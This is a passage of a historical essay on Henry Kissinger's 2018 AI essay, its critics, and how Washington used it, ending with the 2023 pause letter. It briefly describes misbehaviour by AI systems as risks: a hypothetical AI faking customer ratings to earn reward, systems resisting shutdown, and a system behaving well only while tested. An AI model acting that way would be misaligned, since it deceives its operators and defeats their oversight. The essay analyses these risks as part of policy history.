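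A solution to the alignment problem would remove most of this worry, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) calls the question about early correction "control." But Kissinger's explanation of why AI goes wrong differs from the field's. He attributes the errors to machines misunderstanding people, which implies that a more intelligent machine should be safer. Researchers fear that a highly capable system could understand its makers perfectly and still pursue something else. Suppose a company trains a program to keep customers happy and rewards it for high ratings. A crude version might misread a complaint, while a more capable one might know that the company wants happy customers and still fake the ratings, because its training rewarded high ratings.

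Tay is also a weak example, because Twitter users deliberately taught it to repeat abuse. That was at least as much a security failure as a failure to grasp context.

Kissinger also worried that AI may change human thought and values even when it achieves its intended goals. Before computers mastered Go, he wrote, people played it partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life. AlphaGo played only to win, and it won with moves no human had conceived. Kissinger thought this changed the nature of the game for everyone. He then asked whether parents want children to learn values by talking to "untethered algorithms".

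Alignment research would not help here, since AlphaGo did exactly what its designers wanted and Kissinger was worried about the cultural effects of technology that works as intended. In the same passage, though, he raised a difficulty that anyone working on alignment would recognise: engineers cannot write down the right answer if nobody agrees on what it is. AI researchers often suggest adding a requirement that outcomes be ethical or reasonable. Kissinger replied that entire academic disciplines exist because people have failed to agree on what those words mean. He had already given the example of a driverless car that has to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child.

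The last of the three concerns was that AI may reach its goals but be unable to explain its conclusions. This matters to the field because if nobody can follow a system's reasoning, it is hard to check whether the system has the right goals or is only behaving well for now. Kissinger instead feared that people would lose the ability to explain the world to themselves if they came to depend on answers they could not understand. He argued that every civilization has had such explanations, through religion in the Middle Ages and reason in the Enlightenment.

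The difference became clear at the 2021 event, when Schmidt praised halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had discovered by using AI to search a huge number of compounds. Kissinger interrupted to point out that the scientists did not know why it worked, which to him was a small example of the end of the Enlightenment. Someone concerned with alignment would consider halicin a success, because the drug was useful and the software had done what the researchers asked.

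Kissinger finished by asking the US government to consider a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision for AI. He wanted to relate AI to humanistic traditions, and he wanted developers to ask themselves the questions he had raised and build the answers into their work. Hawking and his three colleagues had asked for research on controlling AI and named four institutes that did it, but Kissinger named no institute or researcher and did not ask for money for safety research. One of his arguments for urgency was that other countries had already made AI a major national project. That argument could justify building AI faster as easily as building it more carefully.

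### What he got wrong about the technology

Kissinger's boldest technical claim was that AI differs from ordinary automation because it deals with ends as well as means and "establishes its own objectives". But DeepMind's engineers chose AlphaGo's objective, winning at Go, and the program only learned how to achieve it. Kissinger contradicted himself later in the essay when he wrote that AI knows only one purpose, to win, which is a fair description of AlphaGo. Schmidt did not support the claim either. He said in 2021 that humans still told AI what to do, and he guessed that computers able to set their own objectives were about fifteen years away.

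A weaker version of the claim is true. A program with a fixed final goal can adopt intermediate goals, as a Go program may try to secure a corner because this helps it win. The argument for existential risk depends on intermediate goals of this kind, such as staying switched on, but it doesn't require a machine to choose a new final goal. The paperclip maximiser, for example, is dangerous because it keeps its original goal. A reader who took Kissinger literally would watch for machines that abandon their instructions and overlook the danger of following a badly chosen instruction too well.

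He also called AI "inherently unstable" because, he wrote, AI systems constantly change as they take in new data and immediately try to improve themselves. Some systems do learn while in use. Many others learn during training and stay the same until their developers retrain them, though they can still behave in ways nobody expected. His statement that machines will make bigger mistakes because they learn faster is also imprecise, since the size of a mistake depends mostly on what people have put the machine in charge of.

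Near the end of the essay, Kissinger described what AI does as "unprecedented memorization and computation". This is an odd description of AlphaZero, the chess program he used as his main illustration. As he correctly explained in the next paragraph, its makers gave it only the rules, not human games, so it began with nothing to memorise.

Kissinger's points about unexplained conclusions and disputed values are sound despite these mistakes, because they don't depend on any particular theory of how AI works. His mistake about objectives is more serious because it concerns where a machine's goals come from, which is the subject of the alignment problem.

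### Whether he warned of an existential catastrophe

A copy of Kissinger's essay at the University of São Paulo reproduces The Atlantic's web address for it, which includes the words "ai could mean the end of human history". Somebody at the magazine probably wrote them as a headline for search engines or social media. Kissinger himself asked a much milder question, whether humanity was at the edge of "a new phase of human history".

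His essay gives only limited support to the stronger claim. He mentioned the idea of AI turning on its creators, but attributed it to science fiction and said AI was more likely to cause harm by misreading instructions. His "most ominous concern" was that AI could over time diminish human competence and the human condition, a future in which people survive but have let machines do their thinking for them.

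Existential risk covers more than extinction, however, and a species that had permanently lost the ability to understand its own world might qualify. The comparison with the Incas also suggests something worse than intellectual laziness. But Kissinger did not argue that the loss would be permanent, or that humans would lose control to a machine with goals of its own. He left out every step of the argument for that loss of control, including why a system might resist correction. His essay is therefore at most a partial endorsement of the case for existential risk. On a fair reading, he said that AI could transform civilization for the worse and that small errors might grow into catastrophes.

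Kissinger went further five years later, after chatbots had become popular. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying, "We may well wind up destroying ourselves." He added that machines could soon be able to refuse to let anyone shut them off. This is a clear endorsement, and it includes the idea of resistance to shutdown, which was missing in 2018. People who remember Kissinger as warning of extinction in the Atlantic may be reading the later statement into the earlier one, or may have seen only the essay's web address.

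### The Scientific American reply

*Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, published on Scientific American's blog network, was the most substantial technical answer to the essay. It gave its author's view, not the magazine's. It grouped Kissinger with Musk, Gates and Hawking and described him as believing that AI was probably an existential problem, which overstates what he wrote. It considered him more dangerous than the others, who were scientists and technologists, because a former secretary of state speaks with authority to policymakers and political leaders, so his mistakes could do more damage.

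The main technical criticism was that Kissinger had made a "conflation error" by treating success at games as evidence of success at everything else. Chess and Go are bounded problems, with fixed and complete rules. The blog post contrasts them with an imaginary version of chess that has one set of rules in Chicago on Tuesdays and another in Moscow on Thursdays, and in which players in Sweden can change what a piece does in the middle of a game. Insurance claims and supply chains are unbounded in this way because regulations, demand and technology keep changing, and nobody can write down all the rules even for a bubblegum supply chain.

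Kissinger observed that AlphaZero had mastered chess within hours and asked where AI would be in five years. A good objection to this inference is that AlphaZero could improve so quickly because a computer can play an entire game of chess in an instant and determine for certain who won. An insurance company cannot run through a million realistic claims overnight to see which decisions were fair.

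The objection has held up less well as a forecast. The blog post said that the only way to train AI for an unbounded problem was to feed it massive amounts of data and hope that it could do the job. Chatbot developers have since done roughly this with human writing, and their systems can handle a wide range of tasks that have no rulebook. AlphaZero's success was still poor evidence that AI would soon move beyond games.

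The reply also conceded more to Kissinger than its title suggests. It said that nobody can know in advance whether an AI system will handle an insurance claim ethically, and it mentioned loan-approval systems that turned out to be biased. It also discussed a then-recent accident in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving car killed someone. The car supplied data about its operation but could not explain why it had hit its victim. These cases illustrate two of Kissinger's worries, unintended results and conclusions that nobody can explain. The disagreement was about whether such failures could ever threaten humanity. The reply asserted that no existential threats exist and that there was no proof that they could. A lack of proof is a reason to doubt a danger, but it doesn't rule the danger out.

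The author worried about the harm unnecessary fear could do. Surveys showed that most people were unwilling to ride in self-driving cars, which the author blamed on films such as *The Terminator*, companies that had put the cars on the road before demonstrating their benefits, and warnings from well-known people. The post gave no evidence for how much each contributed. News of a fatal accident is enough to explain a good deal of reluctance, even without Kissinger's essay.

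*henry kissinger's misplaced warnings about artificial intelligence*, a post on the blog World of Weird Things, was ruder. It compared the essay to a padded term paper based on a few Wikipedia articles and complained that fame had given Kissinger a huge platform. It described neural networks, the technique behind AlphaGo, as fancy calculators for well-defined tasks, no more a step towards general intelligence than a rocket engine is towards a science-fiction warp drive. The post did identify Kissinger's main fear, which it called a "slow-motion apocalypse of human thought". In response, it cited doctors who had tested IBM's software for recommending cancer treatments and found many flaws, instead of simply accepting its advice.

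The doctors are a counterexample to the idea that people will accept any computer output, but they knew more about cancer than the software could provide. Kissinger was asking about systems that outperform experts. A doctor who disagrees with such a system may not be able to tell whether she has found an error or failed to understand an insight.

### How people in the field read it

Few AI safety researchers seem to have commented on the essay in public. On 1 June 2018 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, linked to it on its news page. In the notice, *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), CHAI wrote only that "Henry Kissenger writes about the rise of artificial intelligence" and invited people to read the article. The misspelt name may be a sign that CHAI did not treat the essay as a major event.

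Computer scientists outside the field also passed the essay around. Moshe Vardi, a prominent American computer scientist, sent the link to Diego Latella, a researcher in Pisa, who said he was pleased to forward it to an Italian mailing list. Latella's *Henry A. Kissinger* gives no opinion of the argument. This is slight evidence that people with technical knowledge thought a diplomat's essay worth a colleague's time.

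The most revealing discussion took place on an online forum that many people in the field read, where someone posted the essay on 15 May under the heading "AI Could Mean the End of Human History". The dozen or so comments came from a few interested people and don't represent the field as a whole. The commenters argued about three things.

One participant in a discussion of the essay wondered whether Kissinger had consulted leading AI safety researchers or only people from his usual circles who had read a magazine article or two. Another quoted a press report that he had met top AI experts in confidence at the Brook, a private club in Manhattan. Those experts may not have known much about AI safety, which was an obscure specialty at the time. A more optimistic reader thought that Kissinger had grasped several of the most important ideas and had probably talked to Russell, Tegmark or Bostrom.

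Kissinger's later accounts support the sceptics' view. He credited Schmidt with introducing him to researchers and did not mention anyone from the field. He could still have met someone from the field at the Brook, but the essay doesn't require that explanation. A thoughtful person could reach its point about how hard it is to define "ethical" after talking to any philosopher.

The participants also disagreed about what the essay implied about the field. One argued that Kissinger was careful and must have made a serious effort to inform himself, so he had either failed to find the field or found it and decided that its work was not worth attention. Either would be bad news for people trying to influence those with power. The optimist replied that Kissinger had left out technical details because he wanted to lend his name to the basic ideas and build momentum for some kind of government action.

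A third possibility is that Kissinger knew about the field's work but was more interested in something else. His undergraduate thesis at Harvard was about the meaning of history, and his essay reads like a continuation of it. The absence of the field's research agenda from the essay is therefore weak evidence of a failure by the field, but it does show that the field could not rely on a famous person who worried about AI to describe the problem as the field saw it.

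Finally, they discussed whether to welcome government attention at all. Some preferred to leave safety research to companies and non-profit organisations because they feared that officials could not tell useful work from worthless work and would misspend public money. To address this, one suggested that an organisation in contact with politicians could watch for key positions and recommend competent people for them. Others pointed out that the market might reward technologies that increase the risk and neglect those that reduce it, which would leave only governments and philanthropists to pay for safety. The field then depended almost entirely on philanthropists, so this was a strong argument for at least trying to obtain government support. Kissinger's proposal was a poor test of this argument because he had asked for a commission of thinkers rather than a research budget.

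### Yuk Hui's philosophical reply

The philosopher Yuk Hui was more interested in Kissinger's idea of history than in his account of machines. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), he asked why the growing power of machines should mean the Enlightenment had ended, and why this should lead an American statesman to demand that his country make AI a national priority.

Hui begins his answer by observing that the Enlightenment was political as well as intellectual. European powers used ships, maps and weapons to colonise much of the world, and their technology spread their ideas of reason and progress. Other societies came to measure themselves by how far they had advanced along a European path, which Hui calls a "global axis of time". But once others had the technology, they could compete with the West. Oswald Spengler, the German historian who wrote about the decline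 of the West, complained in 1931 that the "white" peoples had been wrong to share their technical knowledge. Spengler was one of the subjects of Kissinger's thesis, and Hui doesn't think this is a coincidence. On Hui's reading, what Kissinger sees as the end of reason is partly the rise of China.

Hui concludes that the Enlightenment has not ended, because AI is a product of the same rationality and carries it further. He thinks the real danger is that all countries are on a single path of technological development, where each has to accelerate or lose its advantage. He describes superintelligence and the intelligence explosion as the apocalyptic end of this path. His alternative is "technodiversity", in which different cultures could develop technology according to their own ideas of how humans relate to the world. He compares it to acceleration in physics, which can be a change of direction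 as well as speed.

Hui identifies a real weakness in the essay. Kissinger wrote about human consciousness in general and then asked for an American vision, citing what other countries were doing, but gave no argument connecting the two. Hui is less convincing on what anyone should do about AI. Engineers from any culture would still have to make a powerful system pursue what they intend, so technodiversity would not solve the alignment problem. It might reduce the pressure to deploy systems before they are safe, which is one premise of the argument for existential risk, but Hui does not explain how a country could choose a different direction while its rivals keep racing. He ends generously, treating Kissinger's essay as an invitation to think and borrowing its closing warning that we may discover we started too late.

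### Whether Kissinger's record discredits the warning

Many people consider Kissinger a war criminal, and some said so in response to his essay. Boing Boing (2018), a popular American blog about technology and culture, introduced him as a man who had abetted Pinochet's coup in Chile, supported Pakistan's genocide in Bangladesh and planned the secret bombing of Indochina. Boing Boing readers discussing the post, *War criminal Henry Kissinger*, took the writer to be Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner.

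Besides insulting Kissinger, Doctorow, if he wrote the post, argued that Kissinger had believed in letting a few clever men decide in secret who would live and who would die. The post said that programmers at large technology companies now make decisions that can ruin people's lives, and that nobody holds them to account. It argued that Kissinger's own politics had helped cause this by strengthening corporations and weakening antimonopoly laws, and that he had then mistaken a metaphor about corporate power for a prediction about the power of machines. This is a version of the distraction objection, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The post's version also relies on Kissinger's record, since a man who had defended unaccountable power was a strange person to warn the public about it.

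The post is an unreliable reading of the essay. It claims that Kissinger expected robots to become "our overlords" as soon as general intelligence arrived, which he did not write. It also says nearly everyone agrees that machines with untraceable reasoning are a problem. If so, Kissinger was right about that problem, and what he did in Cambodia doesn't change that. His record does matter to whether people should rely on his judgment where they can't check the facts themselves, and most readers of a magazine essay on AI are in that position.

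Kissinger himself said he lacked expertise, and a large part of the public did not consider him trustworthy. But one commenter in a discussion thread headed *How the Enlightenment ends* reported not noticing until the end that Kissinger had written the article, and called it a really good read that raised many of the questions AI engineers should ask. One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the essay could persuade people who might have rejected it if they had seen his name first.

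Two other articles, both in Gizmodo, drew opposite conclusions from Kissinger's reputation. *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions* used his past to ridicule what he said about ChatGPT in 2023. *Eric Schmidt and Henry Kissinger* jokingly suggested that if even a power-hungry man like him was worried, maybe everyone should be. People do give extra weight to a warning from someone with no obvious sympathy for the cause, as they would if a tobacco executive told them to stop smoking. But the executive would lose money by saying it, whereas Kissinger lost nothing by worrying about AI and gained a new subject in his nineties.

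After Kissinger died in 2023, the columnist Emil Guillermo wrote in *Henry Kissinger; A.I. doomsday closer than thought* that Asian Americans can be blunt about him because many of their families became refugees from the countries he bombed. An appeal to humanity's future from him is unlikely to win over these families, so a field that wants broad public support would have reason to choose someone else to make it.

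The best case for Kissinger as a messenger rests on his experience with nuclear weapons. Schmidt said in 2021 that the world was safe because Kissinger and his colleagues had worked out doctrines for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, though only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that he wanted the same conversation about AI to take place before a tragedy. He was still defending his friend in 2025, when, according to The Sociable, he told an audience at Harvard that people could disagree with Kissinger's tactics, but that Kissinger had sought a world without a third world war. On this view, Kissinger understood better than most AI researchers how hostile governments can agree to limit a dangerous technology. The claim that he and his colleagues kept the world safe is generous, and opponents would say that the bombing of Cambodia was more than a matter of tactics. Kissinger did have the experience,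 but he made no use of it in the 2018 essay, which weakens this defence because the essay never mentions nuclear weapons or arms control.

The episode did little visible damage to the field. Boing Boing attacked Kissinger, technology companies and American foreign policy, but did not mention alignment researchers. Kissinger had not named any of them either, so readers who despised him had no reason to connect them with him. Readers who admired him, including officials, could learn from the essay that AI was a serious matter for the nation, but not that anyone was working on how to control it.

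## How Washington used Kissinger's essay

In May 2018 James Mattis, the US defence secretary, quoted Kissinger's new essay in a memo asking President Trump for a national strategy on AI. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported on it on 26 August. Hawking's and Musk's warnings had already appeared in government documents, but Mattis was a cabinet member sending a public figure's words directly to the president. Kissinger's essay appeared on 15 May, so unless Mattis saw it early, he quoted it within sixteen days of publication.

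### From a warning to a case for leadership

According to VentureBeat (2018), Mattis told Trump that the United States was not keeping pace with China and recommended a presidential commission. In the text MeriTalk reprinted, the commission should be capable of "inspiring a whole of country effort" to make the United States a leader in defence and in the broader "transformation of the human condition".

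The last phrase comes from Kissinger's complaint that governments were more likely to investigate what AI could do for security and intelligence than to explore how it was transforming the human condition. Mattis ran the largest security bureaucracy in the country, so he was borrowing from a criticism of people in his position. He did keep part of the contrast, since he too treated the transformation as something larger than defence. But Kissinger wanted the government to explore the transformation, which leaves open whether it is welcome, while Mattis wanted the United States to lead it. This suggests that Mattis feared it less than Kissinger did.

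Kissinger and Mattis both wanted a presidential commission, but for different purposes. Kissinger wanted "eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision, so they would have to start by asking what the country should want from AI. Mattis wanted a commission that could inspire a national effort, which assumes that the effort's goal is already settled.

Kissinger never mentioned China in his essay, but he wrote that other countries had made AI a major national project and that the United States had not yet explored its full scope or studied its implications. Edwards (2018) reported in *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* that Mattis wanted to keep up with the AI development plans of China and other countries. Mattis thus presented the country as behind in building AI, while Kissinger had presented it as behind in understanding AI. Kissinger had also written that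 AI deserved a high national priority "above all" so that people could relate it to humanistic traditions. The lines that reporters quoted from Mattis's memo contain nothing similar, though he may have discussed it elsewhere in the memo.

By August, MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, had printed the phrase as a quotation within a quotation, without mentioning Kissinger. VentureBeat did mention him, and advised Trump to listen to his defence secretary. Both articles presented AI as a contest between nations, and neither mentioned the former secretary of state's worry that it might leave people unable to understand their own world.

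Mattis did not have to distort the essay much, given the gap that Yuk Hui later noticed between Kissinger's fears and his call for a national effort. An official looking for an argument for American leadership could find part of one in the last two paragraphs.

### What the essay can and cannot have caused

Congress was already considering an AI commission when Kissinger called for one in May 2018. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, had introduced H.R. 5356, the bill for a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), on 20 March, eight weeks before the essay appeared. ProPublica's *H.R.5356* (2018) lists eight cosponsors, three of them Democrats. A Senate bill with the same title followed on 9 May, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), and died in committee.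 Congress instead created the commission through the annual defence authorisation act, which Trump signed on 13 August. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) described Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

The wording of the commission's mandate is better evidence than the dates alone. The day after Stefanik introduced her bill, Doubleday (2018), in *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*, quoted its mandate to review "the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for the sake of national security. That language predates Kissinger's essay, and the August act contains almost the same sentence, which NSCAI (2020) reproduced in its organisational documents. If Kissinger had changed lawmakers' minds over the summer, the commission's instructions would probably show some trace of a national vision or of humanistic traditions.

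The idea that the United States should lead in AI also predated the essay. In March 2018 Stefanik said it was critical that the country become "the global leader" in AI, according to FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI’s national security benefits*. That same month, Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) described China as a military competitor that was already embracing the technology. China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, and within two months Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) gives both as background to American policy, along with the US defence strategy of January 2018, which listed AI among the key technologies.

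Mattis, too, was already worried about AI before Kissinger's essay appeared. In WIRED's *Defense Secretary James Mattis Envies Silicon Valley’s AI Ascent*, he admitted during a tour of West Coast technology companies that the Pentagon was lagging behind them. The conversation probably took place in 2017, because WIRED asked him about ambitions that China had "recently" announced. In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service reported that the military was already using algorithms in Iraq and Syria to identify targets faster. On 10 May, five days before the essay, the White House announced a committee to advise it on AI research.

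The essay therefore cannot have caused the bill, the commission's mandate or the fear of China, and the commission would almost certainly have been created without it. It gave Mattis a quotation, and perhaps some confidence that a request from the Pentagon would sound statesmanlike. It may also have won over a few members of Congress while they negotiated the defence act, but no record of this has surfaced, and the public learned of Mattis's memo only after Trump had signed the act.

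The effect of Mattis's request for a national strategy is harder to judge. In February 2019, after Mattis had left office, Trump signed an executive order on keeping American dominance in AI, and the Pentagon released a summary of its own AI strategy the next day. According to Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019), the order did not name China, but the Pentagon called the Chinese threat "destabilizing". Axios wrote of an "existential threat to the international order". The Pentagon warned that failing to adopt AI would make its weapons irrelevant and weaken its alliances. It saw the danger as too little AI, nearly the opposite of what Kissinger had written nine months earlier. The memo may have hastened the strategy, but other officials had been asking for the same thing for at least a year.

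### How the commission divided its attention

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, had also drawn Kissinger into the subject, so he may be the reason for any resemblance between the essay and the commission's work. One resemblance appears in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduces the final report of March 2021. In it, Schmidt and his deputy, Robert Work, wrote that Americans had "not yet grappled" with how profoundly AI would affect them. Kissinger could have written the same sentence, except that they went on to specify the economy, national security and welfare.

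None of the sixteen chapters in NSCAI's *The Final Report* is about losing control of AI. The chapters are split equally between two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". According to the report's own summaries, all eight chapters in the second part are about strengthening the American position, through things such as talent, research money, patents, microchips and alliances.

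The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* is similarly one-sided. It names China seven times but does not mention superintelligence or the possibility of a system resisting its operators. It uses "aligning" only to refer to American strengths. It calls for the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

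The commissioners did take some dangers seriously. The fourth chapter of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) covers autonomous weapons and the risks of fighting with AI. At nine pages, it is the longest of the first six chapters. The commissioners' main worry was unintended escalation, for example if two countries' automated systems began exchanging fire before either government had decided to fight. They recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and set up talks with its rivals about AI and crises. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, which Hawking and Musk had demanded in 2015, as neither feasible nor in the American interest.

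Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, drew attention to these warnings in an arms control journal, but noted that the commission had worked from the start to get AI into military operations quickly. The commission's recommendations on nuclear weapons would be useful even to someone worried mainly about misaligned AI. But in the escalation scenario, people lose control of a war, and the machines may be doing exactly what their designers told them to.

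The commission came closest to the alignment problem in NSCAI's *Chapter 7*, on when people are justified in trusting an AI system. According to the chapter, existing systems tend to fail near the limits of their competence, and those limits are hard to find in advance. The commissioners called for research on interpretability, so that users can tell whether a system is operating as intended, and for an entirely new kind of testing. They also wanted agencies to monitor systems in use and catch critical flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters".

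Much of this overlaps with the research priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter, particularly verification and security, and it addresses Kissinger's worry about conclusions that nobody can explain. But the reason the commissioners put first was that leaders will not adopt unpredictable AI systems and Congress will not fund them, so they wanted reliability partly to speed up adoption. They also assumed that a system fails by accident, so their tests might not catch one that behaves well during testing because it has something to gain from passing.

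Eric Horvitz, one of the commissioners, had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, so at least one member of the commission knew about superintelligence. The commission probably left the subject out because Congress had asked for advice on advancing AI, and most experts in 2021 would have considered superintelligence premature in a document about the next ten years.

Schmidt and his colleagues reached the readers they wanted. According to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, the national press paid little attention to their report, but senior officials studied it closely and admired it because it supported what policymakers in both parties already believed. Lucy Suchman, who has long studied AI in warfare, was critical of the report. She identified six premises that she thought the commission had failed to examine, and she discussed the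 "supposed" arms race with China in an interview with Justin Hendrix.

### Kissinger turns to arms control

Kissinger soon adopted part of the idea of a race himself. In *The Metamorphosis*, published in *The Atlantic* in August 2019, he, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that the AI revolution was unstoppable and that attempts to halt it would "cede the future" to other people. This is the usual argument for racing, and Kissinger made it fifteen months after his earlier *Atlantic* essay, in which he had named no rivals. The three also warned that AI might destabilise nuclear détente.

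They expanded the article into a book, *The Age of AI*, in 2021. Nye (2021), a political scientist at Harvard, summarized its warning as a challenge to the primacy human reason has had since the Enlightenment, which was also the subject of Kissinger's original essay. Within a year, Schmidt had put his name to both a book about the threat to human reason and a government plan for winning the AI competition. He may have seen no conflict between them, since someone who thinks AI is inevitable can worry about its effects and still want his own country to build it first.

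The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Kissinger more outspoken. By the following May, Fortune was describing his campaign, at 99, to make people acknowledge the dangers of AI. That October, weeks before his death, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs. They argued that the United States and China should begin talks on limiting the most dangerous uses of AI, as Washington and Moscow had eventually done with nuclear weapons. They acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because private companies are developing AI and software is much easier to copy than a warhead.

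With this proposal, Kissinger finally drew on the experience that made him worth listening to. Like Mattis, he focused on China, but he now proposed an agreement with it. This also gave officials something to do, unlike his 2018 call for a commission of thinkers. Engineers would still not know how to make an AI system pursue what they intend, but an agreement might give them more time to find out.

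Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, appeared in November 2024, a year after his death. Its subtitle includes the word "Hope", and in his review Smith emphasised its vision of unprecedented abundance alongside significant risks to society. Someone who had read only this book could reasonably think Kissinger was an optimist, although his 2023 remarks, taken alone, could be read as warning of extinction.

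The historian Niall Ferguson, who wrote the foreword to *Genesis*, has continued the argument for arms control. Ferguson (2026) modelled the title of *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* on *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, the 1957 book in which Kissinger argued that threatening all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible. Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He calls for a new détente and expects that the companies would have less reason to behave ruthlessly if the two governments competed less frantically. In June 2026 he saw little sign of such an agreement. He also wished that someone of Kissinger's breadth would write an AI counterpart to the 1957 book, which suggests that few public figures have taken over Kissinger's role.

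### Whether talk of a race adds to the danger

In 2018, the same year as the essay and the memo, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* against describing AI development as a race. They thought a race could lead developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely, and that the language of a race was risky even if no race was under way.

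The danger to safety comes from what each side expects of the other. Suppose two companies are each ready to release a powerful system, and proper testing would take three months. If each trusts the other to test, both can do so without falling behind. But if one suspects, even wrongly, that its rival will skip the tests, it will skip them too to avoid coming second, although both companies would have preferred that both test. Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale when one speeds up because it believes the other is racing, and the other speeds up in response. This makes it more likely that someone deploys a misaligned system, which is one of the steps in the argument for existential risk.

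In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order that would have let developers submit advanced models for federal review before releasing them. Ferguson quotes him as explaining that the United States was leading China and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that". Politico attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, so the race with China may have been only the public justification, though one that Trump expected voters to accept. On 2 June he signed a weaker order that asks some companies to submit powerful models voluntarily thirty days before release.

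AI companies have an interest in the same argument. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* accuses them of exploiting fear of China to block safety rules, and traces the idea of an AI arms race to the commission's 2021 report. The accusation is plausible, since Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, has raised more than $125 million while arguing that AI rules would help China gain superiority. But the article's history is wrong, because Stefanik, Mattis and the Pentagon were all talking about a race with China years before the report.

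In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also blames the field. It argues that the military uses both an unproven arms race and speculative talk of existential risk to justify deploying AI systems that would fail the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. If this is right, endorsements like Kissinger's can do harm even when they succeed, because an official who hears that AI is powerful enough to end civilization may conclude that his country must have it first. Mattis's memo fits this pattern reasonably well, although he took from Kissinger the size of the transformation rather than the threat of extinction.

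The institute's own history complicates the case. American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis at the height of the arms race with the Soviet Union, while trying to keep their country ahead. So a race does not always destroy safety standards, and may even create them when the people in charge fear an accident at home as much as a rival abroad. Security scholars still disagree about how much of the danger from AI comes from competition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, presents differing views on whether the greatest risks lie in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before anyone has built AI with general, human-level abilities.

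A defender of Mattis could reply that security officials act only on security arguments. The law required the commission to consider national security, and an adviser who wanted to discuss the end of the Enlightenment would have had no budget for it. Arguments not based on security had a poor record, since the White House had already set superintelligence aside in 2016. The commission could justify research on interpretability on the grounds that soldiers will not use a system they cannot trust. Britain later renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires military and intelligence systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable".

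Those three words are close to what alignment researchers want, and they come from an administration that has resisted most regulation of AI. But the same memorandum orders the agencies to adopt AI faster. It also covers only the systems the agencies use, not those that companies train for everyone else. Officials who want control because it helps them win have a reason to give it up if it starts to slow them down.

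The reply is right that officials listen to security arguments, but those arguments don't have to be about winning. A government that can't control its own AI system is in danger from it even if every rival is far behind. The commission made this kind of argument when it asked for talks with China about escalation, and Kissinger and Allison made one in 2023. Mattis could have made one in 2018, because Kissinger had asked in his essay whether people can correct a faulty AI system early enough.

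## Heads of government and the 2023 extinction statement

Five years after Mattis quoted Kissinger to his president, political leaders began to quote AI researchers to the public. They quoted a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. A famous physicist had publicised a computer scientist's argument in the newspapers in 2014, but this time the computer scientists signed first, alongside the heads of the leading AI companies, and the politicians followed. A prime minister who mentioned extinction could therefore cite people who knew the technology, which Kissinger had not done.

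### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letters of 2015, acted first. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories didn't stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research. These requests went further than those of Hawking and his colleagues, who had asked only for research, and Kissinger, who had asked only for a commission.

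The letter described a broader set of dangers than the field did. The institute asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and whether they should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Propaganda and unemployment do not require superintelligence, and the letter does not use the word "extinction". It cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the dangers of language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender did not endorse the letter, since she had long argued that people should worry about what companies do with AI and not about killer machines from films.

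More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), which put Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak at the top of its report. One later count is more than 50,000 signatures within two months, while the institute's own figure is 31,810, perhaps because it includes only names the institute has checked. Few signatories came from the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

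### Why people signed it

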